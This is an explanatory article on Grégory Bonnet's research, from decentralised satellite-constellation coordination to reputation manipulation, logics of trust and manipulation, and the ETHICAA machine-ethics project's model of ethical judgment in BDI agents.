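# Grégory Bonnet: from coordinating satellites to machine ethics at Caen

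## The doctorate at ONERA in Toulouse: satellites that coordinate themselves (to 2008)

Grégory Bonnet is a French computer scientist at the Université de Caen Normandie, where he leads the Models, Agents, Decision (MAD) team of the GREYC laboratory. He studies groups of programs or robots that have to work together with nobody in charge. His work covers how they cooperate, how some can cheat the others and, since the mid-2010s, how ethical considerations can enter their decisions. His research began with satellites, and he later coordinated ETHICAA, a French national project on ethics in autonomous agents.

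### Agents, machine ethics and the French academic ranks

In this field, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and decides for itself what to do. In his doctoral thesis, *Coopération au sein d'une constellation de satellites*, Bonnet (2008) adds that an agent perceives its environment only locally. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and interact, with no single controller deciding for all of them.

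Bonnet's doctorate contains no machine ethics, which he came to later. Machine ethics is the study of how to represent ethical considerations inside a machine's own decision-making. It covers what a program would need to reject an action because it is wrong, even when the action is possible and useful. The ethics of technology in general is about what people should build and how they should use it.

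A French academic career begins with a doctorate, which usually takes about three years of research. The first permanent university post is maître de conférences, which combines teaching and research. To direct doctoral students in their own right, researchers then need the habilitation à diriger des recherches (HDR), which they obtain by defending a body of work before another jury. The HDR is also usually required to become a professeur des universités, the highest rank.

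### A constellation that runs without the ground

Bonnet defended his thesis, whose title means "Cooperation within a satellite constellation", on 17 November 2008. He prepared it under Catherine Tessier in Toulouse at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre. The space agency CNES and the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space paid for it. Olivier Boissier, a specialist in multi-agent systems, sat on the jury, and he and Tessier later took part in ETHICAA.

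A satellite that takes all its orders from the ground reacts slowly. Bonnet assumed that each satellite is in sight of a ground station only 10 percent of the time. Plans also become outdated, since clouds spoil 80 percent of the images taken with optical instruments. He therefore wanted the satellites to plan on board and divide the imaging tasks among themselves. His model was Fuego, a proposed constellation of twelve small satellites for detecting forest fires.

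The constellations in the thesis have 3 to 16 satellites, whose orbits cross near the poles. Three difficulties come together:

- Observation tasks arrive at any time, while the satellites are already carrying out their plans.
- Each satellite knows only some of the tasks.
- Two satellites can talk only when their orbits cross.

Under these conditions the constellation has to complete as many tasks as it can, as early as it can, with few urgent tasks left over and few pictures taken twice. Each satellite has one instrument, which needs time to turn, so the satellite may not be able to photograph two targets close together. It can also store only a limited number of images until the next download.

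Most earlier planners gave the job to a leading satellite or to the ground, so if the leader failed, all the satellites stopped. Another approach had let satellites drop tasks that they believed others had done, but without any communication between them. Bonnet kept the satellites independent and let them communicate by radio. Because orbits are predictable, every satellite can carry the same timetable, which he calls *Voisins* ("neighbours"). It lists the other satellites within reach of each one at each date. The timetable repeats after a fixed period, and its contacts link every satellite to every other, directly or through relays.

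### Planning alone and spreading the news

Each satellite first plans as if it were alone. It gives every unfinished task in its memory a variable v, which is 1 if the task is in the plan and 0 otherwise, and looks for the values that maximise the sum, over all these tasks, of v divided by the task's priority. Priorities run from 1 (most urgent) to 5, so a task of priority 1 counts five times as much as one of priority 5. The plan cannot include two tasks that exclude each other, or more images than the memory can hold. This is an integer linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem.

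The satellite records the result as intentions. A planned task becomes a proposal and an unplanned one a weak withdrawal, and the next round of planning may reverse either. The two firm intentions, the commitment and the strong withdrawal, come only from coordination, since a satellite on its own has no other satellite to commit to. Every proposal or commitment includes two dates, one for taking the picture and one for downloading it.

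Intentions and tasks then spread through an epidemic protocol, so called because information passes from one agent to the next like an infection. Whenever two satellites meet, each sends the other whatever information the other lacks, including information about other satellites. Every item carries a list of the satellites that already have it, which prevents unnecessary messages, and the date of its last update, so that a newer version replaces an older one if they conflict. According to Bonnet, an item takes at most one period of the timetable to reach the whole constellation.

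### Trust as a count of meetings

Because of that delay, a satellite may rely on an outdated plan. Suppose satellite B proposes to photograph a burning forest, and satellite A hears of it hours later through a relay. By then, B may have dropped the forest for more urgent tasks. Trust models at the time mostly estimated whether a partner was competent or honest, and they assumed that agents could freely exchange opinions about one another. Bonnet assumes that his satellites are honest and cooperative, so A has to judge instead whether B's last announcement still holds.

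A cannot predict new tasks, but it has the timetable, and each meeting is an occasion on which B might receive news and change its plan. So A counts meetings. Let τ* be the date of the last confirmation, meaning the latest date at which B sent a message that reached A, directly or not, and left the proposal unchanged. Let r be the date at which B intends to take the picture. Then

M = | ⋃ Voisins(B, τ) |, over all dates τ with τ* < τ < r

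is the number of satellites that B will meet in between, and A trusts the proposal if and only if M = 0.

In Bonnet's example, B still has five meetings left when A first does the calculation, so A does not trust the proposal. A still does not trust it when B confirms it with two meetings left, but does when B confirms it again with none left. *Coordination despite constrained communications*, a May 2008 talk by Bonnet and Tessier, uses the same figures.

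A timetable from the thesis shows how confirmation works through a relay. Three satellites meet on a schedule that repeats every 20 dates: satellites 1 and 2 meet at dates 2 and 12; satellites 2 and 3 at dates 5 and 15; and satellites 3 and 1 at dates 8 and 16. Satellite 1 makes a proposal at date 7, and satellite 3 receives it directly at date 8. At date 15, satellite 3 meets satellite 2, which had met satellite 1 at date 12 and found the proposal unchanged. Satellite 3 therefore counts from date 13 to satellite 1's next meeting, at date 16. It can rely on the proposed picture if it is due by then, but not if it is due later.

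Bonnet acknowledges that the rule is harsh, because one meeting is enough to destroy trust even if B gets nothing new from it. He allows the threshold to be loosened from one meeting up to a ceiling at which every satellite trusts every other.

### Joining a coalition and leaving it

Many requests cover an area too large for one picture. They break down into elementary tasks, and a request counts only when the satellites have completed all of its tasks. For each request in its memory, a satellite works out a coalition, a group of agents that join to do what none would do as well alone. The coalition's goal is the set of elementary tasks. Its members are the satellites that have proposed or committed to do at least one of these tasks, and its power is the set of tasks that the members cover between them. Each satellite works this out from what it knows, without a founding agreement or a shared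 list of members, so two satellites may get different answers.

If the power falls short of the goal, the members waste the pictures they take. To attract the missing help, a satellite that detects the gap changes the priorities in its own next plan:

new priority = old priority / (1 + number of tasks already covered)

If satellites have taken on three of four tasks, a priority of 4 becomes 4/(1 + 3) = 1, the most urgent level. The closer a coalition is to completion, the stronger the incentive to join it. The customer's original priority does not change.

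The opposite waste occurs when two members intend to take the same picture. What they should do depends on whether both can find out in time. Bonnet calls the conflict soft if they can communicate before the earlier of their two planned dates, or if the other satellite already knows. They then compare how well placed each of them is, using the distance

R = √((p − p\*)² + (d − p\*)²)

where p is a satellite's date for the picture, d its date for the download, and p\* the earliest picture date that any of them offers. A small R means an early picture that spends little time in memory. The satellite with the smallest R, the "expert", commits itself. The others withdraw for good if they trust the expert's proposal, and keep their own proposals if they do not.

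In a hard conflict, the other satellite will not receive word of the clash in time, so the one that has this information must act alone. It withdraws if it trusts at least one of its rivals to take the picture; otherwise it keeps its proposal. Keeping it leads to an extra picture, but guards against misplaced trust, which can leave the task undone.

After each round the satellites replan, using the capacity they have freed. Bonnet proves that, after this replanning, the mechanism does not lower the value of the constellation's overall plan. He does not claim that it finds the best plan, which a decentralised method with partial knowledge cannot ensure. He also derives that once a satellite at distance R has committed itself, some satellite will complete the task by p\* + R/√2. He points out a gap in this guarantee, since a satellite may hand the task to a better-placed one that it trusts,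 which may then drop the task because of new requests before it learns of the conflict.

### What the simulations found

Bonnet wrote a simulator in Java and compared three kinds of constellation. In the first, the satellites never communicate. In the second, they share information about tasks and drop those that another satellite has already completed, which he calls coordination *a posteriori* (after the fact). The third uses coalitions, or coordination *a priori* (in advance).

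Bonnet first counted the messages that three satellites exchanged over six simulated hours. The number of messages grew linearly with the number of tasks, because satellites do not send information the recipient already has. In theory, it could have grown much faster. Coalitions needed more messages than coordination after the fact, which transmits no intentions. Bonnet gives the counts only as curves, for up to 300 tasks and on a scale that ends at 3,500 messages, so the exact difference is hard to read off.

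With three satellites and a fixed stock of 100 tasks, coalitions and coordination after the fact completed nearly the same number of tasks, and both did better than no coordination. The main benefit of coalitions was avoiding duplicates. Their advantage grew when new tasks kept arriving. In a run of 54 simulated hours, the ground sent 40 new requests every six hours to one of the three satellites, each with at least two elementary tasks. Coordination after the fact completed about 20 percent more tasks than no coordination, and 7.5 percent more without duplicates. Coalitions raised these figures by 30 and 50 percent over no coordination. Bonnet had lifted the memory limit for these runs, so the 50 percent is best read as a sign of how much memory coalitions might save on real satellites, where it is limited.

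In a further experiment, Bonnet tested whether coordination can replace hardware. Constellations of 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 16 satellites each received 500 tasks and ran until they had completed them all. He measured speed as the time one satellite needs divided by the time the constellation needs.

| Satellites coordinating after the fact | Satellites in coalitions that match their speed |
| --- | --- |
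| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 |

This is the basis for his claim that a smaller constellation can do the work of a larger one. The claim holds for three of the six sizes, and the comparison is with satellites that already coordinate after the fact, not with satellites that ignore one another. Among constellations that used coalitions, twelve satellites were slower than eight, by roughly 6 percent when calculated from his ratios. Bonnet's explanation is that only satellites on different orbital planes can meet, so four planes of two satellites may allow more meetings than three planes of four. Some of the saving at twelve may therefore come from their poor arrangement.

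Other gains were smaller. Coalitions completed 5 percent more tasks per image than coordination after the fact and 19 percent more than no coordination. Bonnet asks whether the 5 percent gain would justify the cost of developing such satellites. When he doubled the workload from 250 tasks to 500 six hours into a run, the two forms of coordination handled the increase equally well.

The method depends on the shared timetable, which Bonnet calls its intrinsic limit. If a link breaks, the timetable is wrong, and a satellite that receives nothing cannot determine whether its own receiver or its neighbour's transmitter has failed. In an appendix he sketches some remedies, one of which rates the satellite itself instead of its latest proposal. If a satellite should have completed s tasks and has completed c of them, its reputation is (c + 1)/(s + 2), and the operator might exclude it at 0.5 or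 below. He did not test this idea. Taken literally, the threshold would exclude every new satellite, since the formula gives 0.5 when s = c = 0.

### Papers and later planners

Before the defence, Bonnet and Tessier (2007) presented the research in *Collaboration among a satellite swarm* at AAMAS in Honolulu, a leading international conference on multi-agent systems. Their paper on evaluating such a system won the best contribution prize at the 2008 French-language multi-agent conference, and a journal article on the same subject followed in 2009.

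Jonathan Bonnet, Gleizes and colleagues (2016), in *ATLAS*, took part of their description of the planning problem from Grégory Bonnet's thesis. However, they planned on the ground, and objected that the earlier method can only work where satellites can communicate with each other. (Jonathan Bonnet is a different researcher; two co-authors, Marie-Pierre Gleizes and Serge Rainjonneau, had sat on Grégory Bonnet's jury.) More recent work at ONERA coordinates the satellites' users. Picard (2023), in *Enchères et optimisation multiagent pour la planification de tâches d'observation*, uses auctions and distributed optimisation to share out tasks among users who have exclusive rights to stretches of orbit and do not want to reveal their plans. According to Picard, most operators use a simpler "greedy" method, which sorts the observations by priority and start time and puts each into the first free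 slot.

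## From computer networks to cheating and trust among agents (2009 to 2022)

After his doctorate, Bonnet turned from satellites to computer networks. He worked at the Université de Technologie de Troyes, the address he gave in *Modeling User Behavior in P2P Live Video Streaming Systems*, by Ullah, Bonnet and colleagues (2010). In peer-to-peer live video, viewers' computers pass the stream to one another, so a viewer who switches off can interrupt the picture for others. To predict what viewers would do, Ullah and colleagues used existing studies of their behaviour to build a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. It starts as a model of a generic viewer and adapts to each individual through observation. In *Toward User-Classified P2P IPTV Systems* (2013), Bonnet and his co-authors sorted viewers into classes of behaviour and tested the sorting on a thousand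 simulated users over a hundred days. Other papers dealt with aggregation, computing a figure for a whole network, such as an average, when no machine can see all of it. The bibliography *Grégory Bonnet* lists sixteen papers on networks between 2009 and 2014.

The year Caen recruited him is uncertain. By May 2014 he was at GREYC, a joint laboratory of the university, the engineering school ENSICAEN and the national research organisation CNRS. He gave GREYC as his address in *A Study of Sybil Manipulations in Hedonic Games*, by Vallée, Bonnet and colleagues (2014), a paper on agents that use false identities to get into the group they want. By then he had been publishing on cheating for two years.

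### False ratings

In his thesis, Bonnet assumed that the satellites were honest. That assumption is unsafe in an open system, where anyone can join. Agents in such systems often rely on a reputation system, in which they rate one another and use the ratings to choose partners. Cheats can exploit it by raising an agent's reputation with false praise (promotion), lowering it with false complaints (slandering), or shedding a ruined reputation by coming back as newcomers (whitewashing). Several agents can also agree to cheat together (collusion). A single agent can achieve much the same with a Sybil attack, in which it joins under several false identities that honest agents take for separate agents.

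Suppose that ten honest agents rate a provider at 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider creates five false identities, and each adds a rating of 1. The sum of the ratings goes from 3 to 8 and their number from 10 to 15, so the average rises to 0.53. A client who requires at least 0.5 would now accept this provider.

One defence is a central authority that certifies every identity, but this reintroduces the controller that a multi-agent system is supposed to do without. In 2012 Bonnet proposed a protocol that uses a game-theoretic dilemma against malicious coalitions; the French version is *Un protocole fondé sur un dilemme pour se prémunir des collusions* (2013). Vallée and colleagues class it as a search for suspicious clusters in the graph of the system. Colluders who praise one another form such a cluster, but so may honest agents that often work together.

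### Choosing a provider as a gambler would

An agent that knows the providers' reputations must still decide how to use them. If it always goes to the provider with the best reputation, it rewards whoever has inflated theirs, but if it tries others, it will sometimes get bad service. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between testing machines and playing the best one so far.

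In 2014 Bonnet, Thibaut Vallée and François Bourdon treated each provider as a slot machine and simulated several policies for choosing among them. Some policies resisted manipulation better but let manipulators lose nothing, while others were easier to manipulate but made cheaters lose a lot. In his thesis, *Manipulation on multi-agents systems*, Vallée tuned the amount of exploration to the reputation system. Agents then had fewer dealings with malicious agents, and manipulators lost more.

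### Testing whether a report is credible

In *Using KL Divergence for Credibility Assessment* (2015), Vallée and Bonnet then looked for a way to detect the false reports themselves. In their model, an agent i that asks a provider for a service receives a numerical reward that varies randomly around the provider's real level of skill. From its own rewards, i estimates a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. Another agent j can send i the rewards it claims to have received from the same provider, and i uses them to calculate μⱼ and σⱼ. If j is honest, the two sets of figures should grow closer as the agents gain experience with the provider.

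To compare them, Vallée and Bonnet use the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when the two are identical. Agent i finds the report credible if

D( N(μᵢ, σᵢ²) ‖ N(μⱼ, σⱼ²) ) ≤ δ

where N is the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The threshold δ is the divergence that would result if j's mean differed from i's by 1.96σᵢ/√n and the standard deviations were equal, with n the number of rewards in j's report. This is the usual 95 percent margin of error. Since the divergence between two normal distributions with the same σ is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², δ works out at about 1.92/n. A longer report therefore has to match i's experience more closely.

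Suppose, again as an illustration, that i has found a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that two agents each report ten rewards with the same standard deviation. The threshold is 0.19. A report with a mean of 0.4 diverges by 0.125, so i accepts it, but one with a mean of 1 diverges by about 6.1, so i rejects it.

Vallée and Bonnet built three filters on this test:

- KL-filtering rejects every report that fails the test.
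- k-faults rejects all reports from an agent that has sent at least k failing ones.
- k-lottocracy draws k agents at random and accepts a report only if a majority of them find it credible.

They set k to 10 and simulated 100 agents, including a coalition of ten that combined promotion, slandering and whitewashing. They ran each simulation 50 times and measured regret, which is low when agents go to the best providers. When every agent was honest, those that pooled all reports did better than those that relied on their own experience, and KL-filtering and k-faults kept all of this benefit. With the coalition present, pooling without a filter worked badly for 20 honest newcomers who joined after 100 steps. All three filters reduced the damage, and k-lottocracy worked best in the first steps, probably because it draws on the judgment of more experienced agents.

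The hardest case was a system in which every agent was new. The agents had no experience to compare reports against, so they began by discarding the reports and had high regret. After some time they detected the manipulation, and k-faults was then very effective. Vallée and Bonnet show the regrets only as curves, so the gains are hard to quantify. They left tests on established reputation systems such as EigenTrust for later.

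### False identities in hedonic games

A reputation helps an agent choose one partner at a time. When a whole population has to split into groups, each agent's place also depends on what the others want. Hedonic games model this situation by having each agent rank the groups it could belong to only by who is in them. Vallée and colleagues give the example of an online gaming platform, where players like some players, avoid others and can take part in only one match. A division into groups is Nash stable if no player would rather move alone to another group or play solo. If several divisions are stable, a random draw picks one.

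Now let a malicious player m open a second account, s. Vallée and colleagues assume that honest players do not mind a single unknown newcomer in their group. They describe two attacks:

- **Constructive.** Player m declares that it likes all groups equally, so it never asks to move, and gives its real preferences to s. A division that only m's objections had made unstable can now become stable, with s in the group that m wanted. Player m plays there as s and abandons its other place.
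- **Destructive.** Account s asks to join m in every group that m finds unsatisfactory. Since m does not want to be with s, no division with m in such a group can be stable.

In their example with players 1, 2, 3 and m, the two stable divisions are {1, 2} with {3, m}, and {1, 3} with {2, m}. Player m wants to be with player 2 or better, so it has a one in two chance of success. The destructive attack eliminates the first division and makes success certain. The constructive attack would lower m's chances to two in five.

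Vallée and colleagues prove that if neither attack works on a game, no attack with at most one false identity does. A cheat can carry out the attacks without knowing the other players' preferences, but needs to know them to work out in advance whether an attack would benefit it. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for all large games. A cheat who attacks without knowing the outcome risks ending up worse off with the constructive attack, but not with the destructive one.

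They also generated 10,000 random games for each size from 3 to 10 agents. With six agents, the destructive attack worked on only 67 of the 10,000, and beyond seven agents fewer than 10 percent of games were manipulable at all. Real players' preferences are unlikely to be random, so these rates are only a rough guide. Nash stability leaves little to manipulate partly because many games have few stable divisions or none, and when there are none the players reach no agreement.

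Contractual individual stability avoids that problem. A player may move only if nobody in the group it leaves or the group it joins objects, and every game then has at least one stable division. But every game also becomes manipulable, unless m is already sure of a satisfactory group. Account s joins the players that m wants to be with, then uses its veto to stop anyone from leaving or joining. In his thesis, Vallée extended the comparison to core stability, under which no set of agents would gain by breaking away together, and found that core stability was not robust either. In *Hedonic coalition games with multiple solution concepts*, he and Bonnet later questioned the assumption that all agents in a game behave the same way.

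### Sincere but wrong

A credibility filter cannot distinguish a liar from an agent that is honestly mistaken. Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, developed a way to reason about the difference. A modal logic adds operators such as "agent i believes that" to ordinary logic. Christopher Leturc, also at GREYC, and Bonnet write Bᵢp for "i believes p" and Tᵢⱼp for "i trusts in the sincerity of j about p". Their axiom of sincerity connects the two:

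Tᵢⱼp ⇒ BᵢBⱼp

If agent i trusts that agent j is sincere about p, then i believes that j believes p, but i need not believe p. For example, someone can think a man is a good mechanic and still accept that a woman who says he isn't is being sincere.

Another axiom rules out trusting the same agent about both a statement and its opposite. An agent can still trust two others who contradict each other, since both may be sincere. In an earlier logic by Churn-Jung Liau, which deals with trust in another agent's judgment, an agent can instead trust one source about a statement and its opposite, but not two sources that contradict each other.

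Leturc and Bonnet prove that their logic is sound and complete, meaning that its rules derive exactly the formulas valid in its models. They also show that trust in sincerity is not transitive. If i trusts j's sincerity when j vouches for k's sincerity about a statement, i need not trust k, because j may be sincere but wrong. It follows only that i believes that j believes that k believes the statement.

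The logic idealises its agents by requiring anyone who trusts j about p to also trust j about everything that p implies. Leturc and Bonnet consider this reasonable for artificial agents, which they take to be rational, but a real program has limited time to work out what follows from its statements.

### What counts as manipulation

In the work on ratings and groups, manipulation covered any exploitation of a system's rules. In *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, Leturc and Bonnet (2020) use a narrower definition based on social science, in which a manipulator deliberately uses a victim as an instrument and makes sure that the victim does not realise it. BIAT stands for "bringing it about that". The logic has one operator for everything an agent's actions lead to and another for what the agent brings about deliberately. Suppose a driver crashes a car on purpose to collect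 the insurance, and a person dies. An earlier logic by Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor would count both the crash and the death as deliberate, but the new operator for deliberate effects counts only the crash.

With these operators and others for knowledge and belief, Leturc and Bonnet can distinguish manipulation from related notions:

| Notion | What agent i deliberately brings about |
| --- | --- |
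| Manipulation | j does something without knowing that i deliberately brought this about |
| Coercion | j deliberately does something, knowing that i deliberately brought this about |
| Persuasion | j believes something |
| Deception by hiding the source | j believes something without knowing that i deliberately brought this about |

Manipulation has eight forms, which combine three distinctions. The manipulator may make the victim act or prevent the victim from acting, the victim's act may be deliberate or not, and the concealment may concern what the victim knows or what the victim believes. Because manipulation requires concealment, an advertiser who hides subliminal images in an advertisement is manipulating people, while one who openly encourages them to buy is not.

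The definition of coercion is less convincing. Leturc and Bonnet illustrate it with a robber who points a gun, but their formula does not require a threat. An advertiser who gets people to buy something and makes sure they know they are being influenced would also count as coercing them.

Leturc and Bonnet apply the logic to a seller who builds up a customer's trust in order to make a sale. The customer cannot tell whether the seller has this plan, and from this they derive that the seller is manipulating the customer. They also prove a version of the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. If one agent deliberately gets another to do something, the result is also an effect of the first agent's actions. They conclude that a manipulator shares responsibility for illegal acts by the victim. The theorem is weaker than this conclusion, since it does not establish that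 the first agent brought about the result deliberately.

Any such proof is limited to a finite set of statements that the agents can reason about. Finding no manipulation within that set does not rule it out, because the manipulator may be using something outside it.

Leturc and Bonnet also worked with Lorini and Sartor on *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (2021), which presents a logic of how one agent can change another's beliefs to influence its choices. Leturc and Bonnet's 2022 journal article, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems*, returns to their own definition of manipulation and relates it to how other fields of computer science study the subject.

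## The ETHICAA project and agents that judge one another (2014 to 2018)

In a tutorial, Bonnet (2016) summed up his path as "From malicious agents to ethical agents". His work on reputation systems had dealt with agents that cheat. But an honest and competent agent can still act in ways a potential partner finds wrong, such as investing in an industry the partner objects to. Bonnet took up this problem in ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), a project he coordinated with funding from the French National Research Agency (ANR, reference ANR-13-CORD-0006). The project started on 2 January 2014 and lasted 55 months, until the summer of 2018 (ETHICAA).

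### Six partners and their recommendations

| Partner | Expertise |
| --- | --- |
| GREYC, Caen (MAD team) | Reasoning, planning and regulation in multi-agent systems |
| Institut Henri Fayol, Mines Saint-Étienne | Norms, trust and privacy in multi-agent systems |
| LIP6, Sorbonne Université | Symbolic artificial intelligence and automated reasoning |
| ONERA | Decision-making and autonomous robots |
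| Institut Mines-Télécom | Ethical and social effects of digital technology |
| Ardans, a company | Knowledge engineering |

Two people from Bonnet's doctorate took part, Tessier at ONERA and Boissier at Saint-Étienne.

Bonnet (2017), in *Ethics and Autonomous Agents*, listed four aims. The agents should be able to reason about ethics, balance it against their own interests, justify their decisions and manage ethical conflicts with other agents. The project's white paper, *Éthique et agents autonomes* (ETHICAA, 2018), gives the example of an agent that looks after people with diabetes. If a patient is about to eat a chocolate, the agent can warn the patient or alert the doctor. An agent that always alerts the doctor will be unbearable to both patient and doctor, but one that overlooks small lapses needs a way to tell when a lapse is dangerous.

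To study such conflicts, the partners modelled causes and responsibility, built arguments for and against decisions, and developed a method for proving that an agent keeps to a given ethics. In these proofs, a moral rule is a set of acceptable states, an ethical principle sets the priorities among the rules, and an automatic prover checks the agent's behaviour against them. To use this method, certifiers would need the agent's exact program, which a company may want to keep secret. The partners also extended the hedonic games that Bonnet had studied in his work on false identities. They let agents forming groups set their own conditions for taking the others into account, and used this to model freedom, altruism and hedonism as ethics based on virtues.

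In the white paper, the members recommended that developers make agents understandable to users and let users take back control, for example by disabling geolocation. They wanted developers to keep ethical reasoning in separate modules, to examine how their own views shape their models, and to allow for agents and people with different ethics.

They also warned against using numbers that have no basis. Counting victims or money can make sense, but if a developer gives one ethical framework a weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, the only justification for the resulting decision is that it scored highest.

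The members did not consider their own programs ethical. They described a "value" in a machine as a computable and very restricted version of what philosophers mean by the word. An application that contains such values may still need to be reviewed by an ethics committee.

### Morality and ethics

"Morality" and "ethics" come from Latin and Greek words with the same meaning, but French usage distinguishes them. Bonnet and the members of ETHICAA take their distinction from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who in 1990 described morality as a set of binding rules for judging actions and intentions by transcendent values, such as good and evil. He described ethics as a set of optional rules for assessing what people do and say by the way of life it implies. The members add that morality answers the question "What should I do?" and ethics the question "How should I live?"

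In the project's models, morality is a theory of the good, which rates actions as good or bad. Ethics is a theory of the right, which selects an action by reconciling morality with what the agent wants and can do. In *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) give the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple. The theft is immoral, but many people would accept it as right. It would no longer be right if the orphan could get the apple honestly, because rightness depends on the alternatives.

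The judgment model separates morals from ethics by their place in the calculation, and no longer by Deleuze's distinction between binding and optional rules. In the white paper, Kant's categorical imperative is an example of an unconditional moral command, but in the model it is an example of an ethical principle.

### From a situation to a right action

As a doctoral student, Nicolas Cointe developed the judgment model with Bonnet and Boissier. They presented it at the AAMAS conference in 2016 in the paper *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*. Cointe defended his thesis on ethical judgment at Mines Saint-Étienne in December 2017.

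The model extends the BDI agent, whose decisions programmers model with beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs describe the world as the agent takes it to be, desires are its goals, and an intention is an action it has chosen. An ordinary BDI agent looks for a possible action that serves its desires. Cointe and his co-authors add a moral and an ethical evaluation before the choice:

world → beliefs and desires → possible and desired actions → moral actions → right actions

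They illustrate the model with characters from Robin Hood. Robin, who has money, meets Paul, who is poor, while the rich Prince John is nearby. Robin can give Paul money, steal from John on Paul's behalf, or wait.

The first step is awareness of the situation, in which a function turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires. Robin believes that Paul is poor, that John is rich and that he himself is not poor. He wants Paul to stop being poor.

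Next, the agent evaluates its actions, each of which has conditions and consequences. An action is possible if the agent believes that its conditions hold, and desired if the agent wants either the action itself or its consequences. Giving requires that the giver is not poor, and Robin meets this condition, so all three actions are possible. Robin desires to give to Paul and to steal for him, since either would end Paul's poverty, but does not desire to wait.

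The moral evaluation uses two kinds of knowledge. Value supports link actions to values, and moral rules then rate actions or values in a given situation. Bonnet (2023), in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, writes one value support as

⟨any, poor(a), ¬poor(a), generosity, promote⟩

This means that any action that makes a poor agent no longer poor promotes generosity. Bonnet combines this definition with two moral rules: a generous action is highly moral, and giving something to a poor agent is moral. The first rule belongs to virtue ethics, which is based on values, and the second to deontology, which is based on duties. The model can also express consequentialist rules, which are based on results.

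Suppose Robin also has a rule that stealing is immoral. Giving then counts as moral under both of Bonnet's rules. Stealing for Paul is highly moral because it too ends Paul's poverty, but it is also immoral under the rule against stealing. No rule applies to waiting.

The agent now needs ethical principles, which decide whether an action is right. Bonnet uses three:

- **P1:** An action is right if it is possible, desired and moral according to at least one moral rule.
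- **P2:** An action is right if it is not immoral under any moral rule.
- **P3:** An action is right if it satisfies the doctrine of double effect.

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Thomas Aquinas, permits some acts that have both good and bad effects. The act itself must be good or neutral, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for accepting the bad effect must be serious enough. Stealing for Paul fails the first condition because Robin regards theft as bad in itself. Waiting passes if it counts as a neutral act with no bad effect of its own.

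| Action | P1 | P3 | P2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give Paul money | Right | Right | Right |
| Steal from John for Paul | Right | Not right | Not right |
| Wait | Not right | Right | Right |

The last step, judgment, depends on an order of preference among the principles. Bonnet puts P1 first, then P3, then P2. Giving and stealing both satisfy P1, so P1 alone leaves Robin with a dilemma, which in this model means a choice that a principle cannot settle. If the agent breaks ties with the next principle, P3 rules out stealing, so giving is the only right action and becomes Robin's intention.

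Now suppose Robin has no money, so he cannot give. Of the two actions left, only stealing satisfies P1, so it becomes the right action. But Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, had put the same principles in the order P3, P2, P1, under which Robin should wait. Two agents that share every moral rule can therefore judge different actions to be right if they order the principles differently.

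### Judging another agent

An agent can apply the same procedure to what others do. It works out which actions would have been right and checks whether the other agent's action is among them. The result depends on whose knowledge it uses:

- In a blind judgment, the judge knows only what the other agent did, and relies on its own beliefs, moral rules and principles.
- In a partly informed judgment, it replaces some of these with the other agent's. It might use the other's beliefs about the situation, its moral rules and values, or its principles and their order.
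- In a fully informed judgment, it uses all of the other agent's knowledge, and so checks whether the other agent is true to its own ethics.

Cointe and colleagues tested this in a small program in which Little John gives money to Peter. Robin believes that Peter is not poor, so he finds the gift unethical in a blind judgment. Little John believes that Peter is poor, and when Robin judges again using Little John's beliefs, he finds the gift ethical. A judge can also apply rules that it does not follow itself, as when a patient judges a doctor by the code of medical ethics.

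One action is little to go on, so the judge combines its verdicts over a period into an image of the other agent:

image = total weight of the actions that conform ÷ total weight of all the actions judged

An ethical image describes whether the actions were right, and a moral image describes whether they satisfied a chosen set of moral rules. In his 2023 slides, Bonnet calls an image below 0.4 "faulty", one between 0.4 and 0.6 "neutral", and one above 0.6 "conformant".

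The choice of weights can change the image. Suppose a trader makes nine small trades that the judge finds right and one large trade that it finds wrong. With equal weights, the image is 0.9, which is conformant. If the large trade weighs as much as the nine others together, the image falls to 0.5, which is neutral. Equal weights could therefore let a cheat build up a good image through small favours, much like the seller in Leturc and Bonnet's work on manipulation.

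An agent can have a good image of another without trusting it. In the model, trusting is an action that changes the agent's beliefs instead of the world, so the agent can apply moral rules to trust itself. A forgiving agent considers only recent judgments, while an intransigent one trusts only agents whose behaviour it judges ethical. Bonnet suggests, for example, a rule that it is moral to be intransigent with agents on which human lives depend. Once an agent trusts another, it can cooperate with it or delegate actions to it.

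### Ethical investors on a simulated market

In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier tried the model on asset management, where investors already publish ethical policies that a programmer can turn into rules. They simulated a stock market with three kinds of traders. Ten agents per asset placed random orders to create activity. Eight "zero-ethics" agents speculated on price trends. They bought when the 20-minute average price was above the 40-minute average and sold when it was not, but did the reverse when the price moved unusually far from its average. Two ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades they desired, then applied the model's ethical judgment to those trades. Each agent began with a random portfolio worth about €500.

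The ethical agents valued the environment. They rated trading in Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment, as moral because the company had an environmental label. The energy company EDF produces nuclear power, so trading in it went against the promotion of renewable energy but supported the fight against climate change. The agents therefore rated it as both moral and immoral.

Their principles, in order of preference, allowed trades that were:

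1. possible, desired, moral and not immoral
2. possible, desired and not immoral
3. possible, moral, not immoral and not undesired.

The number of EDF shares in an ethical agent's portfolio never changed. The agent traded Legrand most often and turned to other shares when no moral trade was available. Cointe and colleagues show only one of the two ethical agents' portfolios, which they call representative.

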